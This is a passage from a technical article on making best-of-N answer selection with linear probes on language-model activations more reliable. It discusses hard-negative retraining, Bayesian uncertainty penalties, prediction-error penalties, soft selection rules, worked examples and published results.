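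The table compares this probe with a fixed one at a target error rate of 10%. "Saved" is the share of reasoning steps that the program skipped. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and the probes used Qwen2.5-32B's activations for each step. Only the first row uses the same kind of problems as the training data.

| Test problems | Fixed probe: saved | Fixed probe: errors | Updated probe: saved | Updated probe: errors |
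|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mathematics | 38.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 2.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.3% | 27.0% | 71.5% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 5.0% |

On familiar problems, the updated probe saved more steps with almost the same error rate. Both error rates are slightly above the target, although Zhou and colleagues describe the errors at low targets as slightly below it. With about 900 test problems, one percentage point is about one standard error, so an excess that small doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

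On GPQA it clearly failed, with three times the allowed errors. A second version of the updated probe, which first compresses the activations, still had an error rate of 21%. The guarantee holds only for problems like those used to set the threshold, and the updates did not restore it. The 15% error rate on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence because it probably reflects only three errors in about 20 problems.

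The error rates also leave out problems that the model never solved. This appears to have excluded 98 of the 1,000 familiar test problems, leaving 902. Adding those 98 to the roughly 99 errors from early stopping gives wrong answers on about 20% of the 1,000 problems. Leaving out the unsolved problems can suit a user who wants to save computation, because stopping early does no harm on a problem that the model would have failed anyway. A user deciding how far to trust the returned answer needs the higher figure.

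The experiment used one line of reasoning per problem, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in best-of-N. That would require the same kind of test on the selected candidates.

### Retraining on the wrong answers that won

Changing which candidate wins requires changing the probe's weights. One approach is to run the search on labelled training questions, collect the wrong answers that won, and retrain the probe with these included. Ordinary training data contain few of these examples, called hard negatives, just as the training set in the length example had few 900-token answers.

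Training on winners alone can create a new fault. In the same example, a length-only probe trained on the winners would learn to score 300-token answers above 900-token ones. Because the probe is linear, it would extend that trend and give 100-token answers the highest score, about 0.78, although only half of them are right. The next best-of-64 search would return almost only 100-token answers, and accuracy would fall from 56% to 50%. The new training set should therefore also include ordinary answers. Even then, a linear probe that uses only length must give its highest score to either the longest or the shortest answers, so retraining helps only if the activations contain something better than length to rank by.

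A brief literature search found no measured results for probes retrained in this way. The nearest results come from other scorers, and they differ. *HNR-DAC* (2026) trained a text-based model to find the paragraph of a scientific paper that bears on a claim. Training with wrong paragraphs that an earlier version of the model had scored highly, instead of random wrong paragraphs, changed the ranking itself, putting the right paragraph first 26 to 30 percentage points more often.

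In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), a verifier judged whether an image contained the object that a phrase described. Training it on harder negatives raised its accuracy from 65% to 82% on one set of images without the object. But the verifier mainly rejected more often, and it did not get better at ranking present objects above absent ones. Changing the threshold could have had much the same effect without retraining.

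To tell these two outcomes apart in probes, a test could train one probe on 500 extra labelled answers that won a search and another on 500 extra labelled ordinary answers, then compare their within-question AUROC and best-of-N accuracy on new questions. If only the scores' overall level changed, both measures would stay the same. Recalibration has to come after retraining, because the retrained probe picks different winners and any correction fitted to the old ones no longer applies.

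## Scoring that subtracts for uncertainty

Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each score can change which candidate wins a best-of-N search, unlike recalibrating the scores with a single curve, because the estimate depends on the candidate's activation as well as its score. If two candidates both score 0.9 but only one resembles the training data, their adjusted scores can differ, and a search that uses them can return a different winner.

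### A linear probe with uncertain weights

Ordinary logistic regression produces one weight vector. A Bayesian linear probe produces a probability distribution over weight vectors, which is narrow in directions where the training data determine the weights and wide elsewhere. The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, treats this distribution as normal, centres it on the fitted weights ŵ and takes its covariance from the curvature of the fit:

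Σ = ( I/τ² + p₁(1 − p₁)h₁h₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)hₙhₙᵀ )⁻¹

τ is the prior standard deviation of each weight, hᵢ is the activation of training answer i, and pᵢ is its score. Each training answer reduces uncertainty in the direction of its activation, and answers with scores near 0.5 reduce it most.

The adjusted score of a new candidate with activation h follows in three steps, which treat the constant b as one more weight and append a 1 to h:

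1. A weighted sum of normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed. The candidate's logit therefore has mean z = ŵ·h and variance v = hᵀΣh.
2. The chance that the answer is right is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution.
3. That average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid closely resembles a cumulative normal curve with the same slope at zero, and for that curve the average is exact. Converting back gives

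adjusted score = sigmoid( z / √(1 + πv/8) )

Two candidates for the same question show how this can change the winner.

| Candidate | Logit | Variance v | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A search on raw scores returns A, but a search on adjusted scores returns B. With the same logits, A would have the higher adjusted score as long as its variance was below about 6.5.

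A variance of 20 is large but possible. Under the conditions of the earlier standard-error formula, v is about 4D²/n, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data and n is the number of training answers. With 2,048 entries per activation and 10,000 training answers, an ordinary activation has a D of about 45 and a v of about 0.8. For a v of 20, candidate A would have to be about five times as far from the centre.

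The adjustment also covers directions in which the training activations never vary. The Bayesian probe's weight on such a direction has mean zero and variance τ², so a candidate's value of x in that direction adds x²τ² to v.

Dividing the logit moves the score toward 0.5, so the adjusted score is higher than the raw one when the raw score is below 0.5. Suppose every candidate for a hard question has a negative logit. A candidate with a logit of −1 and no variance keeps its score of 0.27, while one with a logit of −1.5 and a variance of 20 rises from 0.18 to 0.38 and is selected. If the variances are right, the second candidate is the better choice. A pessimistic score instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, z − k√v, so uncertainty always lowers the score. With k = 1, A's logit falls to −0.5 and B's to 1.5.

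If the prior and the linear model are right, the adjusted score avoids the optimizer's curse, as Bayesian estimates generally do, but only on average over the posterior distribution of weight vectors. A particular probe has one set of errors, and those same errors affect the search on every question.

### What the variance leaves out

The variance v measures how well the data determine the weights of a linear probe, but not whether a linear probe is the right model. In the earlier example of a probe that scores only length, the 900-token answers scored 0.91 but were right 40% of the time. With the same 1,000 training answers and no prior, the variance of their logit is about 0.18, which lowers the score only to 0.90. A pessimistic score would rank them below the 300-token answers only with a k of nearly 5. The variance is small because the training data determine the slope quite precisely,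 even though the relation between length and correctness is not a straight line.

More data can make this worse, because the variance shrinks even when the model is wrong. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* that as training continues, uncertainty about the weights falls toward zero, and confidence then depends on how much data the classifier has seen instead of on the evidence about a particular input. Their method adds a little variance to every weight before each batch of training data, which keeps the total variance from falling below a floor. With image features from a frozen vision model, it reduced false alarms in detecting unfamiliar images by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 compared with the better of two alternatives. The experiments did not involve language models or a search.

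*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the Bayesian approach for best-of-N, though it used a text-based reward model. It computed a variance gᵀΣg for each response, where g records how much the reward changes with each fine-tuned weight. For a linear probe, g is h, so this is the same formula. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters scored them, and the search subtracted k times the standard deviation or k times the variance from each score.

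Without a penalty, the quality of the selected response, as scored by a larger reward model, eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Both penalties helped considerably, and the variance version may have been slightly better. The larger model had also supplied the training labels for the small one, so the experiment shows that the penalty reduces the small model's errors in imitating the larger one. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalty would help find correct answers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists related work, including reward models that estimate label noise and lack of knowledge separately.

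### Ensembles and distances

A probe ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several probes. The search uses their average score minus a multiple of the spread, or their lowest score. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and retraining it with another random seed yields the same probe, so the probes must be trained on different data, such as random resamples of the training questions. The spread of their logits then estimates much the same quantity as √v, without a large covariance matrix.

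The members also make many of the same mistakes. If long answers are right more often in the training set, they will be right more often in nearly every resample, and every member will give length a positive weight. A very long wrong answer then gets a high score from all of them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on reward models in which a search exploited all the members of an ensemble, and a finding that ensembles of last layers, which are similar to probe ensembles, brought only limited improvement. Whole-model ensembles did better, probably because their members compute different features. In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, an ensemble of reward models clearly outperformed a single one. Probes on different layers, or on averaged tokens and the last token, might differ from each other more than resampled probes on one layer do, though they would all still be trained on the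 same labels.

A distance penalty subtracts more from a probe's score the further the activation lies from the training data, and it needs no second probe or labels. It misses errors on activations close to the training data, including most of the overestimates behind the optimizer's curse. It also penalises unusual values that don't affect the probe's score. The Bayesian probe shares this second weakness, because v depends on the position of h, and on the fitted weights only through the training scores.

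Distances can also be slow to compute. Zabolotnyi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance took 7.5 seconds per batch with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for a linear probe, although another distance method took only 29 milliseconds. Their own method, ALIEN, copies the final layer of a text classifier and trains the copy to predict the classifier's mistakes. It had the highest AUROC in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and language model. But each text has only one predicted label, so ALIEN has not been tested on outputs selected from several candidates.

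Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, attach a variance to the internal activation functions of a frozen network. The variance grows with distance from stored training activations and passes forward to the output. To save time, the method compares each input with only the 50 nearest cluster centres, which can raise the estimated uncertainty but not lower it. The method does not change the network's predictions, so a search that ranks by them would return the same winner unless it also subtracted the variance. The tests, on language modelling, images and regression, measured calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs but not selection.

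### A penalty from prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block ran the most direct test of a distance-like penalty under heavy selection, again with a text-based reward model. They adapted an idea from reinforcement learning, where some programs encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Their method, which they call "caution", instead subtracts the prediction error from the score.

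1. Llama-3.2-3B writes ordinary solutions to GSM8K training problems, up to 5,000 in all. Nobody has to mark them right or wrong.
2. A small network learns to predict the activations that each solution produces at the tenth layer of the reward model.
3. During a search, the program computes the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations of each candidate. This error is usually small for solutions like those in the training set and larger for others.
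4. It rescales rewards and errors to the same spread, subtracts the weighted error from the reward, and returns the candidate with the highest result.

The extra computation per candidate is of the same order as running the reward model. That would be a large relative increase for a probe, which takes almost no computation to run, though a smaller predictor on the probe's own activations might be enough.

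The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K solutions, so the other two benchmarks test it on problems from outside its training distribution. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N | BigBench-Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
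| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward alone at N = 512, but the penalty alone achieved 8.8 of those points. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone was more accurate than the combination, by 11 points on BigBench-Hard. Searching on the reward alone at N = 512 chose a correct answer on BigBench-Hard only 1.7% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that a penalty makes a useful score safe to maximise. They fit better with the reward being a bad score that the search should mostly have ignored.

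The required answer format probably explains much of why a penalty that contains no information about correctness does surprisingly well. The prompt asked for a final line with the answer after four hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution without this line had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates but fell to 996th place after the penalty. For another problem, a correct solution that included the line rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues write that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty filters out the badly formatted ones.

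The low accuracy on MATH-500 also suggests a problem with format or unfinished solutions. Llama-3.2-3B got 39% of MATH problems right with a single sample in the SWIFT experiments, but no method here exceeded 14%. The paper doesn't compare against a rule that discards candidates without the final line and then picks the highest reward. That comparison would show how much the penalty adds beyond format.

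Other results do suggest that the choice of activations matters. When the small network learned to predict the output of a network with random weights, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's activations. Predictors built like the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. If a predictor also works well on unusual answers, its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

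Yu and colleagues also prove that a penalty of this kind helps in a simplified setting. Activations are normally distributed, and true quality depends only on certain directions. The score has the right weights in those directions but false weights in all the others. Best-of-N then achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible gain,

1 / √(1 + e²)

where e² is the variance of the score's error divided by the variance of true quality. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 71% for every N. With a suitable penalty on the false directions, the shortfall has an upper limit that does not depend on N. The best possible gain keeps growing, so the penalised search must eventually win, though the growth is slow.

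The proof assumes that the predictor's training data lie entirely in the directions that determine quality. Under this assumption, anything unusual is irrelevant to quality, so penalising it cannot hurt. But in real activations, an unusual direction may be what marks a correct solution.

### Rules that select less strictly

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the scores alone and maximise them less strictly. Soft Best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with the score:

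chance of returning candidate i = exp(β·sᵢ) / ( exp(β·s₁) + … + exp(β·s_N) )

With β = 0 the choice is purely random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, one overrated candidate scores 1, and 63 sound ones score 0.5. Best-of-64 always returns the overrated candidate. The soft rule returns it 46% of the time with β = 8 and 4% of the time with β = 2. If the candidate that scores 1 were instead the only right one, the soft rule would miss it 54% of the time with β = 8 and 96% of the time with β = 2.

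The soft rule also tightens the earlier limit on how much a search can favour rare answers. For scores between 0 and 1, it multiplies an answer's probability by at most the following factor, instead of N:

N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))

With N = 512 and β = 3, this factor is about 19. If answers of some kind make up 0.1% of the model's output and always score highest, best-of-512 returns one 40% of the time, but the soft rule does so less than 2% of the time. As N grows, the factor approaches e^β, about 20, so more sampling can't make the selection much stronger. Unlike best-of-N, the soft rule depends on the size of the scores and not just their order, so recalibrating them changes what it returns.

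In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive upper bounds on the loss from both rules. The bound for best-of-N depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer. The bound for the soft rule depends on an average that emphasises large errors, plus a penalty for softness that shrinks as β grows. The soft rule therefore has the better guarantee when a few errors are much larger than the rest, though its actual loss may not be lower.

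In the experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language model judged how harmless the selected replies were. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and the soft rule reduced the decline. Switching to a strong reward model made far more difference than using the soft rule. The plotted averages all lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 with the weak reward model, but ranged up to about 0.85 with the strong one.

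*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule with a similar purpose. It penalises concentration on answers that the model rarely writes, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, which weighs very large increases in probability especially heavily. The ideal rule multiplies the probability of an answer with score s by an amount proportional to max(0, s − c), where c is a cutoff. Above the cutoff, this weight grows linearly with the score, whereas the soft rule's weight grows exponentially. Since the program cannot list every possible answer, it approximates the ideal rule by sampling answers and accepting or rejecting each one at random.

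Once there are enough samples to approximate that target, more samples change little. Huang and colleagues prove that the rule's expected quality doesn't fall as N grows, and in their GSM8K experiments its accuracy levelled off while that of best-of-N declined. In several cases they found that it also reached a higher peak than best-of-N. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Adam Block) with Huang's, consider the rule too conservative, because for most combinations of model and scorer it has difficulty beating best-of-N at the best N. Avoiding a decline is useful mainly to someone who cannot find that N.

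HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, uses answers labelled with their true quality to solve directly for the setting at which more selection stops helping. It first replaces the scores with their ranks. For best-of-N, it then sets the derivative of the earlier formula for V_N to zero. For the soft rule, it finds the setting at which score rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns. If higher-ranked answers among these were still better, the search should select more strictly, and if they were worse, less strictly.

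They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and quality among the highest-scoring responses. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, the best soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples. With trained reward models, some scorers were so misleading that the best setting was β = 0, which means choosing at random. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter, but this isn't always true in practice. Plotting accuracy over the whole range of N or β uses the same labels and would reveal any second change of direction.

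None of these rules distinguishes a reliable high score from an unreliable one. In the table with candidates A and B, the soft rule still returns A more often than B. An uncertainty penalty can reverse that order, and a soft rule can still work on the penalised scores. When Yu and colleagues combined the two on GSM8K, the results were about as stable as with the penalty alone.

### Rare correct answers and the size of the penalty

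A penalty on unusual answers also discards correct answers that happen to be unusual. Suppose most solutions to a hard problem make the same mistake and have a logit of 2 and a variance of 1, while a rare correct solution by another method has a logit of 3 and a variance of 9. The correct solution has the higher raw score, 0.95 to 0.88, but the common mistake has the higher adjusted score, 0.84 to 0.80. The logits and variances don't distinguish this case from that of A and B, where the lower-scoring candidate seemed the safer choice.

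A strong penalty for uncertainty would push the search back toward typical answers, much as a majority vote does. This matters most on problems where a large search helps most. If half of a model's answers are right, a few samples are enough. If 2% are right, 64 samples include at least one right answer 73% of the time, and the scorer has to pick it out from dozens of more typical wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every selection rule. If right answers make up a share p of what the model writes, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores on ordinary answers, then in the worst case the search falls short of always returning a right answer by at least

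¼ · ε / √p

The theorem covers p up to 1/16. With ε = 0.05, the worst-case shortfall is about 6 percentage points when 5% of answers are right and 40 points when 0.1% are. A scorer may do much better in practice, but no form of caution can remove the worst-case loss, because an average error that small still allows large errors on rare answers.

Rare answers do not always have unfamiliar activations, though. Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified some correct answers that the model almost never generated. A short factual answer can be improbable for one question and still produce an activation much like those of other correct answers. A penalty based on the probe's training activations could leave such an answer's score largely unchanged, whereas a rule that limits how far the search departs from the model's own probabilities would still count against it.

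The right strength for the penalty depends on how often unusual high scorers are wrong, and measuring that requires labelled answers. In the next table, Yu and colleagues' search used only the reward at a weight of 0 and only the penalty at a weight of 1.

| Weight on the penalty | GSM8K accuracy at the best N | GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
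| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Accuracy changes little for weights between 0.6 and 1. The paper's appendix gives the weight for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main GSM8K results. The comparison of weights used the same benchmark as the headline result, so choosing the best weight from it adds another small optimizer's curse. The best weight could also be quite different for a better scorer.

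For a probe, the safest procedure is to run the planned search on labelled questions with several weights, including 0, and with the penalty alone, then confirm the best option on other questions. Every option can use the same sampled answers, which makes the comparison fairly precise. If changing the weight changes whether the winner is right on 10% of 500 questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The test should use the same N as the finished system, because a penalty that helps at N = 512 may do nothing at N = 4 except discard good candidates.

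The Bayesian adjusted score has no k, but its prior standard deviation τ has a similar effect, because a larger τ increases the variance where training data are scarce. A pessimistic score with a positive k is deliberately too low for most candidates, so it is not a probability of being right. If a program needs a probability, it has to fit a recalibration curve to the winners that the penalised search returns.
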